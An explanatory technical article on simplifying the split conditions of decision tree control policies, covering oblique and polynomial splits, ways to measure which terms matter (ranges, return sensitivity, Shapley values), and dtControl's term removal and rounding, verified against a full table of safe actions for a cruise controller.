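# Simplifying the split conditions of decision tree policies: readable rules, preserved behaviour and exact verification

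## What is a decision tree policy, and why can its rules be hard to read?

A decision tree policy controls a system through nested if-then-else tests, with an action at the end of every path. Researchers have built such policies for heating systems, cars, simulated robots and video games, largely because people can read them. A tree is easy to read when each test uses one measured quantity, such as whether a room is below 20 degrees. Many trees instead test weighted sums of several quantities, which are harder to read because a sum can have as many terms as the system has sensors. Simplifying such a tree means dropping some of those terms and rounding the numbers in the rest, ideally without changing what the policy does.

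*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) describes a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. The *state* of this system is a list of the ten room temperatures. An *action* is a setting of the two heaters, such as (1,1) for both on. A *policy*, which engineers call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The policy and the building form a closed loop, because the heaters change the temperatures and the policy chooses its next action from the new temperatures. A different action at nine o'clock can therefore put the building into states at ten o'clock that it would otherwise never have entered.

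In many systems the designer also defines a reward for each step, such as one point for every minute in which all the rooms are comfortable. The policy's *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

Each inner node of a decision tree has two children and holds a *split condition*, a test that is either true or false in a given state. Each leaf holds an action, or a set of permitted actions if the policy allows more than one. To find the action for a state, one starts at the top node, the root, moves to the left child if the root's condition is true and to the right child if it is false, and repeats this at each node until reaching a leaf. Ashok and colleagues trace the path for a state in which the ten rooms measure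 20.1, 20.2 and so on up to 21.0 degrees. The root compares the second room's temperature with a threshold of 20.625 degrees. That room is at 20.2, so the path goes left, and one more test leads to the leaf (1,1). The whole tree has three split conditions and four leaves. It replaces a table of 52,488 pairs of states and permitted actions, and a reader can see at once that only two of the ten rooms need a temperature sensor.

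### Three kinds of split condition

The heating tree is easy to read because each condition compares one variable with a threshold, in the form xᵢ ≤ c. This is called an *axis-aligned* split because it cuts parallel to an axis on a graph of the state variables. Such splits also suit learning programs, because a variable that takes k different values in the data has only k − 1 thresholds worth trying, so a program can try them all.

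An *oblique* split tests a weighted sum, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, and cuts the graph along a straight line at any angle. There are infinitely many possible weights, so programs have to use heuristics to find good ones. A *polynomial* split also allows products and powers of variables, so its boundary can curve. It is often a natural choice when the physics is polynomial. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) accepts any formula f(s) ≤ c that an expert supplies, including ones with logarithms and trigonometric functions.

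A small case shows how much an oblique split can save. Suppose a heater runs on a battery. The temperature T takes whole values from 16 to 25 degrees and the charge B takes the values 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, which makes 100 states. The policy heats more generously when the battery is fuller: up to 16 degrees at 10 per cent charge, up to 17 degrees at 20 per cent, and so on up to 25 degrees at full charge. One oblique condition captures this exactly:

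10T − B ≤ 150

An axis-aligned tree needs 18 conditions for the same policy, because each of its leaves covers a rectangle of the grid. For example, the states (16, 10) and (17, 20) are both on the edge of the heating region, but any rectangle that contains both also contains (17, 10), where the heater must stay off. Each of the ten edge states therefore needs its own leaf, and by the same argument so does each of the nine "off" states just across the boundary. A tree with these nineteen leaves has eighteen inner nodes, and a staircase of alternating tests on T and B is enough to build it. With 100 steps per variable, the axis-aligned tree needs 198 conditions, while the oblique tree still has one. If T and B vary continuously, no finite axis-aligned tree is exact.

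The single condition is harder to read than any of the eighteen, though. Its left side subtracts a percentage from a temperature, which only makes sense if the number 10 has the unit "percentage points per degree". The 150 is neither a temperature nor a charge that anyone could check on a display. With two terms, a patient reader can still rearrange the condition into something meaningful (heat if the charge is at least ten times the number of degrees above 15). With eight or ten terms, and weights that a program has fitted to several decimal places, there is little hope of doing so. The developers of dtControl 2.0 acknowledge that weights chosen by a heuristic and unnatural combinations of variables can make their own tool's results harder to explain.

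The savings are smaller on realistic problems than on the toy grid. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2022) report in *Algebraically Explainable Controllers* that oblique splits cut the tree for one cruise-control controller from 869 nodes to 369, which they still consider far too large to understand. A polynomial that a person had derived from the equations of motion reduced the tree to 11 nodes.

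### Where decision tree policies come from

Many tree policies are derived from neural networks. A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) often performs well, but nobody can read its thousands of weights, so researchers train a tree to imitate it. Such a tree is called a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is how closely its actions match the network's. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. In the first round, the network controls the system while the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to them. In later rounds, the tree controls the system and the network only supplies the correct action for each state the tree reaches. The program adds these examples to the data and refits the tree.

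The later rounds matter because the tree's own actions determine which states it reaches. One mistake may take it to a state the network never visited, which the first round's data do not cover. In the experiments of Kohler and colleagues, imitation with one round did worse than imitation with several. A further variant weights each state s by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the network can expect from s and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect after taking action a in s. This gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose more return. The surrogate need not be axis-aligned. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that turns networks into tree programs with oblique tests.

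Other researchers train the tree itself on rewards, with no network to imitate. The difficulty is that a yes-or-no test gives gradient descent, the standard training method, nothing to work with: a tiny change of a threshold usually changes no action at all. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each test during training by a smooth function of a weighted sum,

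μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ))),

where β holds the weights, φ is the threshold and α sets how steeply the value climbs from 0 to 1. After training they keep only the variable with the largest weight in each node and turn the smooth function back into a hard test. This is term-dropping at its most drastic, and its effect varied wildly between tasks. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the average return barely moved, from 500 to 499.5. On a lunar-landing task it fell from 97.9 to −88. The conversion also hardened the tests and reduced each leaf to one action, so the dropped terms need not bear all the blame.

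Later methods avoid the conversion. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *SYMPOL* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) keep the one-variable tests throughout training. SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows a tree from a single leaf and splits a leaf only when the expected gain in return exceeds a threshold. On a robot-navigation task, its trees had at most a tenth as many nodes as those of an older method and achieved a higher return.

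The heating tree comes from a table of safe actions. Programs such as model checkers can take a mathematical model of a system, compute which actions are safe in each state, and write the results to an enormous table. Ashok and colleagues convert this table into a tree. If all states in the table share an action, their algorithm makes a leaf. Otherwise it picks the split condition that leaves the two groups of states least mixed, and repeats the process on each group. It measures mixture by the entropy −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ, where pᵤ is the share of states with action u; the entropy is zero when only one action is left.

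Ordinary machine learning stops such a process early to avoid fitting noise in the data. Here the table contains no noise and carries a safety guarantee, so the program continues until every leaf is pure. The size of the tree depends heavily on how the program handles states with several safe actions. For the heating system, a tree that kept every permitted action had 8,648 split conditions. Using a simple method to choose one action per state before building the tree reduced this to 2,703. The program produced the tree with three conditions only when it chose the actions during construction, favouring the most frequent permitted action. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs*, extend the conversion to policies with memory, using trees to describe the stationary parts and a small state machine to switch between them.

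### How well people read trees and linear rules

Most experiments on readability test simulatability, meaning whether a participant who sees the policy or model and an input can work out the output by hand. The experimenters record accuracy and time, and often a rating. *ReShap* (2026) follows this design with 50 people, who infer a tree's actions in the video game MsPacman and then rate their trust in the tree.

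The largest of these experiments tested classification, where a model answers yes or no, rather than control. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant simulated a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Of the 930, 717 got the right answer with the tree (77 per cent), 592 with the logistic regression (64 per cent) and 556 with the network (60 per cent). Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer. This time 719 were correct with the tree, 579 with the logistic regression and 499 with the network, which is statistically no better than guessing.

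Logistic regression is the closest model in this experiment to an oblique split. Participants had to multiply each input by its weight, add up the products and compare the result with a threshold. They also had to put the sum through an exponential formula first, which an oblique split does not require, so the gap between logistic regression and the trees probably overstates the difficulty of a plain weighted sum. On the other hand, Slack and colleagues had rotated the data in three of their four datasets, and rotation makes axis-aligned trees large. One of the trees they print has an answer ten levels down. People still followed the trees more reliably than the sums, although their accuracy dropped as the paths got longer.

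Experiments on actual policies are smaller but have similar results. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a tree, a rule list and a simplified network for CartPole, and asked them what each model would do in five states. The participants rated the tree and the list higher than the network, and were faster with both. In the study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people rated trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than networks.

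People do not always prefer decision trees or perform best with them. In the experiment for *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from a description in words, but they preferred to use the description, and those with little computing experience did better with one version of it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) found that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with binary trees, ordinary rules or oblique rules.

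Because user studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues tried to measure readability without them. They trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on tasks that ranged from CartPole to simulated robots and Atari games. The policies belonged to 15 classes, which included linear policies as well as axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks of several sizes. The researchers rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out, a step they call unfolding. They then measured the time the program needs to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

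The two measurements can rank trees and networks differently. Trees are more readable than networks when readability is measured by time, which matches the user studies. When it is measured by size, a network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the tree's program contains every branch even though each decision uses only one path. No policy class gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small network did on lunar landing, and a tree did on the game Pong. None of the readable policies reached the score that counts as solving Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 variables.

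Processor time is a doubtful measure of how hard conditions are to read, especially oblique ones, because a computer multiplies and adds almost as fast as it compares, while a person working by hand does not. Kohler and colleagues also left open how much sparsity, meaning weights that are exactly zero, helps people read a linear policy. So the best available evidence shows that people follow single-variable tests more reliably than weighted sums, but not how much a reader gains when a sum is cut from eight terms to two.

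### What readable rules are for

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) write in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* that a readable policy helps engineers maintain it, adapt it to new requirements and supply the arguments needed for certification. For a policy to be readable, they say, each decision must be small enough to hold in working memory, and the reader must be able to relate it to real states of the system.

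Reading a tree can also expose faults. Ashok and colleagues noticed from a small cruise-control tree that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away, and traced this to an error in the model of the system. Marton and colleagues used readable trees to detect misbehaviour that might have gone unnoticed in a network. Paleja and colleagues print a lunar-landing tree in which one path sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2 if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero. An engineer can check such a path against an awkward case or edit a threshold directly.

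That tree also gives an idea of how much simplification can reduce performance. Its leaves hold small formulas, and the printed version allows only one variable per formula. Trees with this limit earned an average return of 190, just short of the 200 that counts as a successful landing. With two variables per formula the average was 258, and with all eight it was 301. Split conditions involve a similar trade-off. A tree with axis-aligned splits has short conditions but may need hundreds of them. Oblique splits can sharply reduce the number of nodes, but their conditions are longer. Three oblique splits over the ten room temperatures could contain thirty weights.

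## Which terms in a split condition count as small?

A term with a small coefficient can still have a large effect. In the heater rule 10T − B ≤ 150, the temperature T has a coefficient of 10 and the battery charge B has a coefficient of −1. The temperature ranges from 16 to 25 degrees, so 10T varies by 90. The charge ranges from 10 to 100 per cent, so B also varies by 90, and the two terms can change the sum by the same amount. If a programmer stores the charge as a fraction between 0.1 and 1, the rule becomes 10T − 100B ≤ 150. The charge's coefficient is now ten times the temperature's in size, but the heater behaves the same as before.

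Dividing a variable by σ multiplies its coefficient by σ, because wᵢxᵢ = (wᵢσ)(xᵢ/σ). Multiplying a whole condition by a positive number also rescales every coefficient, but the policy still chooses the same actions. A cut-off such as "drop every term with a coefficient below 0.1" is therefore meaningful only once the units and the overall scale are fixed.

The same problem occurs in regression. scikit-learn's documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* illustrates it with a model of hourly wages. Union membership has the largest coefficient, 0.117 in absolute value, compared with 0.035 for a year of work experience. But membership is either 0 or 1, while experience varies by decades. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation gives about 0.05 for membership and 0.43 for experience.

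The same correction works for split conditions. Multiplying each coefficient by the variable's range gives the most the term can contribute, while multiplying by its standard deviation gives a typical contribution. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, prefers the standard deviation. In *ORCAID*, a method for turning neural-network policies into rules, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) rescale every continuous variable to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient already reflects the variable's range when they compare it with a cut-off.

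Rousseeuw also subtracts each variable's average before measuring its term. The constant part of a term belongs in the threshold, and only the variation around it should count towards the term's size. In the heater example, deleting B from the rule leaves 10T ≤ 150, so the heater never comes on, because the temperature never falls below 16. Replacing B with its average of 55 gives 10T ≤ 205, and the heater runs up to 20 degrees, which is at least a sensible policy.

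### The CartPole rule

CartPole is a convenient test case because its variables centre on zero and one condition is enough to solve it. According to Gymnasium's reference page, *Cart Pole*, the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step and earns one point per step, up to 500. The episode ends early if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track or the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians). The state is the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω.

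Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, trained oblique trees to imitate neural networks on CartPole and six other control tasks. Their CartPole tree has a single condition:

4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003

The cart goes left if this is true and right if it is false. Trees of this size earned the full 500 points. The tree has seven parameters (four weights, the threshold and two actions), and the network it imitates has 9,155. For the lunar-landing task, Engelhardt and colleagues needed three conditions and 31 parameters, against 9,797 in the network. Their trees for two other tasks were larger, with 156 parameters for swinging up and balancing a pendulum and 890 for a version of CartPole in which the policy must first swing the pole up. The last tree is seven levels deep and has 127 conditions with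 five weights each, so a reader would like to see many of its terms dropped.

Judged by raw coefficients, θ is the most important variable in the CartPole rule, followed by x, ω and v. This order depends on the units, as it did for the heater. If the angle is measured in degrees and everything else stays the same, the coefficient of θ drops from 19.1 to 0.33, and θ falls to third place.

The position term (x) ranks first by range. It can reach 4.904 × 2.4 ≈ 11.8 before the episode ends, while the angle term can reach only 19.1497 × 0.2095 ≈ 4.0.

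Gymnasium sets no limits on the two velocities, so their terms can be infinitely large unless someone chooses a bound. *Control with adaptive Q-learning* (2020) derives the cart's bound from the geometry of the track. The cart can travel at most 4.8 metres without ending the episode, and a time step lasts 0.02 seconds, which gives a top speed of 240 metres per second. Similar reasoning gives 21 radians per second for the pole. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) samples training states using hand-picked limits of 2.4 for the cart's velocity and 0.418 for the pole's. The table shows the largest size each term can reach under these choices, and also among the states in which an episode can start, where all four variables lie within 0.05 of zero.

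| Term | Raw coefficient (size) | Start states | Failure limits for x and θ, velocities as in *CANDERE-COACH* | Failure limits for x and θ, velocities as in *Control with adaptive Q-learning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4.904 | 0.25 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| v | 0.183 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 43.9 |
| θ | 19.150 | 0.96 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ω | 1.520 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 31.9 |

With the theoretical top speeds, v becomes the most important variable and θ the least. The experiments below show that this ranking is badly wrong. The bound is calculated correctly, but it is far too loose because no real episode comes close to it.

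The remedy is to take the ranges from states recorded while running the policy. Engelhardt and colleagues compute ranges this way, although they use them to decide where to sample training data, not to rank terms. They take the lowest and highest value of each variable that the network visited, extend the interval at both ends by 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data), and cut it off at any formal limit. Recorded ranges would also help with x, because the policy has already failed at 2.4 and a cart under good control should spend its time much closer to the middle.

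Recorded ranges depend on which policy was in control, as a surrogate's training data do. A term that looks negligible in the states the network visits can matter in states that only the simplified tree reaches, so it is safer to record the simplified tree's states too.

### Changing a weight and measuring the return

A more direct approach is to change a weight, run the policy again and measure the drop in return. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for the CartPole rule, varying each weight on its own from −100 to 200 per cent of its fitted value. This range includes reversing, dropping and doubling the term.

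The angle was the most important variable. The return began to fall with a lower weight on the angle but stayed at its maximum with a higher one. The cart's velocity was the least important, since no value of its weight, including the reversed ones, made any difference. Setting that weight to zero and varying the others again gave essentially the same results, so the rule works just as well with three terms as with four.

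Ranking the terms by return therefore puts θ first, whereas ranking them by range put x first. This is probably partly because the position term only reaches 11.8 at the end of the track. The reward also matters, because CartPole gives one point per step wherever the cart is. Being off-centre loses no points until the cart reaches the limit, but a push in the wrong direction when the pole is already tilting can soon end the episode. The range does not reflect this because it contains no information about the task.

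Doubling one weight gives the same policy as halving all the other weights and the threshold, since only the proportions matter. So if the return stays at 500 when the weight of θ doubles, it also stays at 500 when the weights of x, v and ω are halved together with the threshold.

The most sensitive parameter was the threshold, which has to stay close to zero because the return falls quickly on either side. However, the comparison with the weights is not quite fair. Engelhardt and colleagues could not vary the threshold in percentages of itself, because twice −0.0003 is still almost zero. They moved it up and down by the average size of the four weights, which is about 6.4. With a threshold of 4.0, the cart in the middle and nothing moving, the policy would push left until the pole leaned 12 degrees to the right, which ends the episode. Much of the tested range therefore had no chance of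 working. How sensitive a parameter looks depends on the size of the steps, and so again on the choice of units. Even a sensitive threshold does not need many decimals. Rounding −0.0003 to zero shifts the angle at which the policy changes direction by less than a thousandth of a degree.

For the lunar lander, Engelhardt and colleagues varied each variable's weight in all three conditions at once. Raising a weight reduced the return slowly, and lowering it reduced the return faster. The vertical velocity mattered most, then the angle, then the horizontal velocity. The two signals that show whether each leg is touching the ground mattered least. Setting their weights to zero removed six of the tree's 24 weights and changed the results only slightly. This is because the signals stay at zero for most of the flight, and by the time a leg touches down, the landing has usually already succeeded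 or failed. Judging the signals by their range would not have revealed this, because each one covers its whole range from 0 to 1 in an ordinary landing.

In the CartPole rule, the most important variable had the largest weight and the least important had the smallest. Engelhardt and colleagues call this a coincidence and found that it did not hold in many other conditions they examined. They do not report how many, or whether multiplying each weight by its variable's range would have matched importance better. The latter would be useful to know because ranges take much less computation than returns.

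The group had been less careful before. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, present another one-condition policy for CartPole:

2.788x − 1.843v + 41.16θ + 1.870ω < −0.0080

They took the large coefficient of θ there as a sign that the policy is most sensitive to the angle. That was probably right, but the same reasoning would have made v about as important as ω, since their coefficients are nearly equal. This rule also achieved a perfect score, on a shorter, 200-step version of the task. Its weight for v, relative to θ, is almost five times as large as in the later rule, and its weight for x is just over a quarter as large. The smaller weights can evidently vary a lot without hurting performance on CartPole, and their fitted values depend a good deal on chance during training.

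### Where the measures go wrong

All these measures can fail when variables move together. Suppose a and b are the readings of two thermometers in the same room and c is the outdoor temperature, each as a deviation from its usual value. A program has fitted the condition

10a − 10b + c ≤ 0

The two thermometers agree, so the first two terms cancel and c alone decides the action. Yet c has the smallest coefficient and may well have the smallest contribution by range. Testing the terms one at a time is also misleading. Dropping any one of the three ruins the policy, so all three look essential, even though one could drop a and b together without changing the policy. The condition a + b ≤ 0 can lead to the opposite mistake. One can drop either term without harm, so both look unnecessary, but dropping both leaves no rule.

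Rousseeuw deliberately constructed a case like the first one. In a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, he replaced two variables, the duration in months and the number of clients responsible for the loan, with their sum and their difference, which had a correlation above 0.99 with each other. The model's predictions stayed the same, but each new term varied more than the whole prediction did, and the two terms partly cancelled each other. The wage example from scikit-learn shows how unstable such coefficients are. Age and experience rise together, and when the model was refitted on different parts of the data, their coefficients had opposite signs, but which one was positive changed between fits. After age was removed from the model, the coefficient of experience became more stable.

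Correlated variables are common in control, partly because the policy itself creates the correlations. A policy that balances something tends to hold the system close to the boundary of its split condition. Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) found this by plotting each state's distance from the boundary. Near the boundary, the terms add up to roughly the threshold, so if the threshold is close to zero, any large terms must cancel each other most of the time.

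A term can also matter only in rare states. Suppose that dropping a term loses the entire return in one episode out of a thousand. Engelhardt and colleagues score each tree on 100 episodes, and there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them would include the rare case. A longer test would include it, but the average return would still fall by only 0.1 per cent, so the term would still count as small. That may be acceptable for a policy that plays a game, but hardly for one that controls a car's brakes. The standard deviation has the same problem, because rare values barely affect it. The range is a more cautious measure, provided the rare state is in the data or lies within known physical limits.

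### Shapley values

One-at-a-time tests miss joint effects, and Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known way to include them. The idea is to add a variable to every possible group of the other variables and average the improvement. If R(S) is the return when the policy can use only the variables in the group S, then the Shapley value of variable j among n variables is

φⱼ = (1/n) Σ [R(S ∪ {j}) − R(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

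where the sum runs over all groups S without j, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. In the condition a + b ≤ 0, each thermometer gets half the credit, where the one-at-a-time test gave both of them none. This is a fairer account of what each contributes, but it does not directly answer the question of what to drop. Both values are well above zero, and yet one of the thermometers is redundant.

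Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With n variables there are 2ⁿ groups (16 for CartPole, 256 for the lunar lander and 1,024 for a building with ten room temperatures), and each group needs many episodes of its own. Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) consider this prohibitive for most control problems. They point out that their own test is in one respect more informative, because it distinguishes strengthening a variable from weakening it, whereas a Shapley value only compares presence with absence. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, also regard the amount of computation as an obstacle and propose a faster approximation called FastSVERL.

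A common shortcut is SHAP, a family of approximations that researchers usually apply to a policy's actions rather than its return. A variable then counts as important if it changes what the policy does, even if the change doesn't affect the return. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested how well this importance predicts a variable's effect on return, using neural networks trained on six simulated tasks. They computed the SHAP importance of every variable, then replaced one variable at a time with its average in the network's input and measured the return over 100 episodes. If SHAP is a good guide, replacing a more important variable should leave a lower return, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1. It was −0.91 for a swimming robot and −0.83 for the lunar lander, but only between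 −0.53 and −0.69 for three robots that walk or run, and −0.04 for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

The robots needed some variables with low SHAP importance to stay upright. Other effects did not show up in averages. For example, when the swimmer could not observe the angle of its front segment, it did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. Hiding several variables together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone was harmless, which is the a + b ≤ 0 problem in a real policy.

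In Hopper, hiding any single variable was disastrous for the trained network. But when Engelhardt and colleagues trained new networks without one of the variables, most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the network with all eleven. Only three variables were hard to replace. A trained policy can therefore depend on a variable that the task doesn't require. Similarly, a term that is too important to delete from a split condition may become unnecessary once the remaining weights are refitted without it.

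## How can terms be removed when every state of the controller is listed?

The effect of deleting a term and refitting the condition is easiest to judge when a model checker has computed the policy, because a program can then compare the refitted condition with every row of the table of safe actions. This comparison needs no test episodes, and it detects even a term that matters in only one state out of a million.

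Ashok and colleagues already rely on this in dtControl, whose trees match every row. Many of the tables are *permissive*, which means they allow several actions in the same state. A tree represents a permissive policy if and only if every state ends in a leaf with the same set of actions as its row. A weaker requirement is that each leaf has at least one action that is safe in all of its states. This also prevents accidents, but it removes some of the allowed actions, sometimes with odd results.

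Jüngermann and colleagues extended dtControl with a procedure that shortens conditions without changing any row. They developed it mainly on a cruise-control model in which one car follows another in a single lane. The state is the car's own speed e, the front car's speed f and the gap d between them. Every second, each car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2. Speeds run from −6 (reversing) to 20, and the distance sensor reaches 250. The model checker UPPAAL Stratego produces a table of 320,523 states, in a file of more than 400 megabytes. The tree for this controller still had 369 nodes with oblique splits.

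### From the table to a condition

To find a condition for a node, the program picks one set of permitted actions, labels the states that have that set +1 and all others −1, and looks for a boundary between the two groups. It uses a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) with the widest margin, the distance to the nearest points on either side.

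No flat boundary separates the cruise-control states, because braking distances grow with the square of speed. Jüngermann and colleagues therefore add columns to the table for the squares and products of the variables, such as e², ef and de. A flat boundary in the larger table is a quadratic condition in the original variables. Curved boundaries usually come from a polynomial kernel, but that computation had not finished after an hour on this much data.

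The first result is unreadable. Besides e, f and d, UPPAAL Stratego exports the current accelerations of both cars, which have no bearing on what is safe next, and two internal variables that never change. With their products included, one condition had 25 terms and a constant. Some of these terms are duplicates. The gap d and the product of d with one of the internal variables both have the coefficient −1.004058. That internal variable evidently always equals 1, so these are two copies of the same term, each with half the weight. Both speeds are duplicated in the same way.

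### Removing and rounding terms

The program first looks for whole variables to remove. It deletes one column and groups the rows that have become identical. If two rows in a group permit different actions, there is a *collision*, and the policy needs the variable. If there are no collisions, the program removes the variable at once, before it tests the next one. Otherwise it might remove two variables that can each replace the other, like the two thermometers in a + b ≤ 0. For the cruise controller, all four extra variables go, which leaves nine terms:

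−0.000463d² + 0.008656de − 0.549255e² − 0.005078df + 0.046916ef + 0.496888f² + 2.043519d − 10.25286e + 6.138132f − 39.685041 ≤ 0

If this is true, the car must not accelerate.

The next step is to try removing individual terms, starting with the one with the smallest coefficient, −0.000463 d². Although the coefficient is small, the term can reach −29 because d can reach 250. Suppose the car is travelling at 18, the front car is reversing at 6 and the gap is 199. The left side of the condition is then −0.8, and the car must not accelerate. Without the d² term, the left side would be 17.5, and the condition would wrongly allow the car to accelerate.

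The program therefore removes the term's column and retrains the support vector machine on the same rows, so that the other weights can shift to compensate. If the new boundary still separates every row correctly, the term stays out. Otherwise, the program restores it and tries the next one. In the cruise condition, this removes d², de, df and ef. Relative to the coefficient of d, that of e² moves from −0.269 to −0.25 and that of f² from 0.243 to 0.25. In the example state, the finished condition again forbids the car to accelerate.

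The four terms were in the condition only because they widened the margin. In ordinary machine learning, a wide margin protects against errors on new data. Here the table already contains all the data, so Jüngermann and colleagues can give up the wide margin to get a shorter formula.

This step can remove more terms than the collision count suggests because it only has to be correct on the rows that reach the node, it only has to separate one set of actions from the rest, and it can drop d² while keeping d. The collision count also does not measure the shape of the boundary. It shows that some function of the remaining variables gives the right actions, but that function may be complicated. Jüngermann and colleagues draw a small dataset in which either of two variables can be removed without causing collisions, but only one of the removals leaves points that a single line can separate.

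Removing the smallest coefficient first is a crude rule, since the size of a coefficient depends on units. With a full table, a bad order can leave the condition longer than necessary but cannot make the policy wrong, because the check against the rows rejects every harmful removal. If either of two terms could be removed but not both, the program removes one and never goes back to try removing the other instead. *Learning Algebraic Predicates for Explainable Controllers* (Jüngermann, 2021), the thesis behind the method, leaves this problem to future work.

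The last two steps simplify the coefficients without retraining. The program first scales the whole condition so that the coefficient closest to 1 becomes exactly 1. Then it rounds the others, trying the roughest value first. For a coefficient of 8.165839, it tries 10, then 8, then 8.2, and keeps the first value that doesn't change the result for any row.

### Numerical problems

Rounding reduces the margin, so tiny arithmetic errors can matter. These errors can arise because the support vector machine works on standardised columns (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the program has to convert the coefficients back before printing them. A rounded value might pass the test in one form and fail in the other. The program therefore tests a value slightly beyond the rounded one, as Jüngermann and colleagues explain in an appendix. To round 2.953 to 3, it tests 3.00001, and if that changes no row,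 3 is probably safe too.

Very large coefficients are another problem. Their example is

2x₁ − 3x₂ + 10¹⁸x₃ − 10¹⁸ ≤ 0.

When x₃ is 1, the two huge terms cancel and 2x₁ − 3x₂ should determine the result. But standard floating-point numbers hold only about 16 digits, so the small terms can be rounded away before the cancellation. When such coefficients appear, the program adds two artificial data points for each column, at the same place but with opposite labels, and trains again. No boundary can classify both points correctly, and the penalty for the misclassified one grows with the absolute value of the linear expression at that point, which keeps the coefficients small. The artificial points have a thousandth of the weight of real ones, so they barely change the fit.

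If a coefficient's absolute value is still above 10⁷, or is nonzero and below 10⁻⁷, the program moves the coefficient to the nearest limit, which may change some decisions. The guarantee comes from a final check rather than from these measures. dtControl runs every row through the finished tree, using the coefficients it will print, and reports an error rate if any row is wrong.

### The cruise-control tree

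Short conditions alone reduced the tree to 37 nodes. Two changes to the way the program chooses among conditions brought it down to 11.

The first concerns entropy, which favours splits that leave both sides fairly pure overall. In the cruise table, the states that permit all three actions outnumber those with any other set by 20 to 1. Entropy can therefore favour a split that scatters a small group over both sides, and the tree then has to separate that group twice. Jüngermann and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure computed for one set of actions at a time. For a set y, let p be its share of the states on one side of the split. The program computes −p log₂ p for each side and averages the two values in proportion to the number of states. The split's score is the lowest average over all sets y. A split that isolates one set scores 0, the best possible score. The new measure reduced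 the tree to 25 nodes.

The second change was to accept a quadratic condition only if it scored at least ten times better than the best axis-aligned one. The program then handles the car's minimum and maximum speeds with simple tests before it looks for the quadratic boundary between safe and unsafe acceleration. This change helps here only when combined with the first. With ordinary entropy, it gave 353 nodes.

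Jüngermann prints the finished tree. Written as rules, it reads:

```
if 0.25e² − 0.25f² − d + 4e − 3f + 11.5 > 0:
    brake
else if e ≤ −5:
    if −0.333de + f − 9 ≤ 0:  hold speed
    else:                     hold speed or accelerate
else if e > 19:
    brake or hold speed
else if −0.25e² + 0.25f² + d − 5e + 3f − 19.5 ≤ 0:
    brake or hold speed
else:
    brake, hold speed or accelerate
```

The last condition has a physical explanation. To decide whether the car may accelerate, assume the worst: the front car brakes at once and keeps braking until it reaches −6. The car itself accelerates for one second, to e + 2, and then brakes until it also reaches −6. Braking from a speed v down to −6 covers a distance of (v² − 36)/4, so the car travels

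(e + 1) + ((e + 2)² − 36)/4.

The front car covers (f² − 36)/4 while braking. It then reverses at 6 for the (e − f + 4)/2 seconds that the car behind still needs, which adds −3(e − f + 4). Subtracting one distance from the other gives the final gap:

d − 0.25e² + 0.25f² − 5e + 3f − 14

The squared terms are braking distances. The other speed terms come from the one second of acceleration and from the time during which only one car is still slowing down. The derivation assumes that the car is at least as fast as the one in front, but the check against the table shows that the condition also gives the right answer in the listed states where the car is slower.

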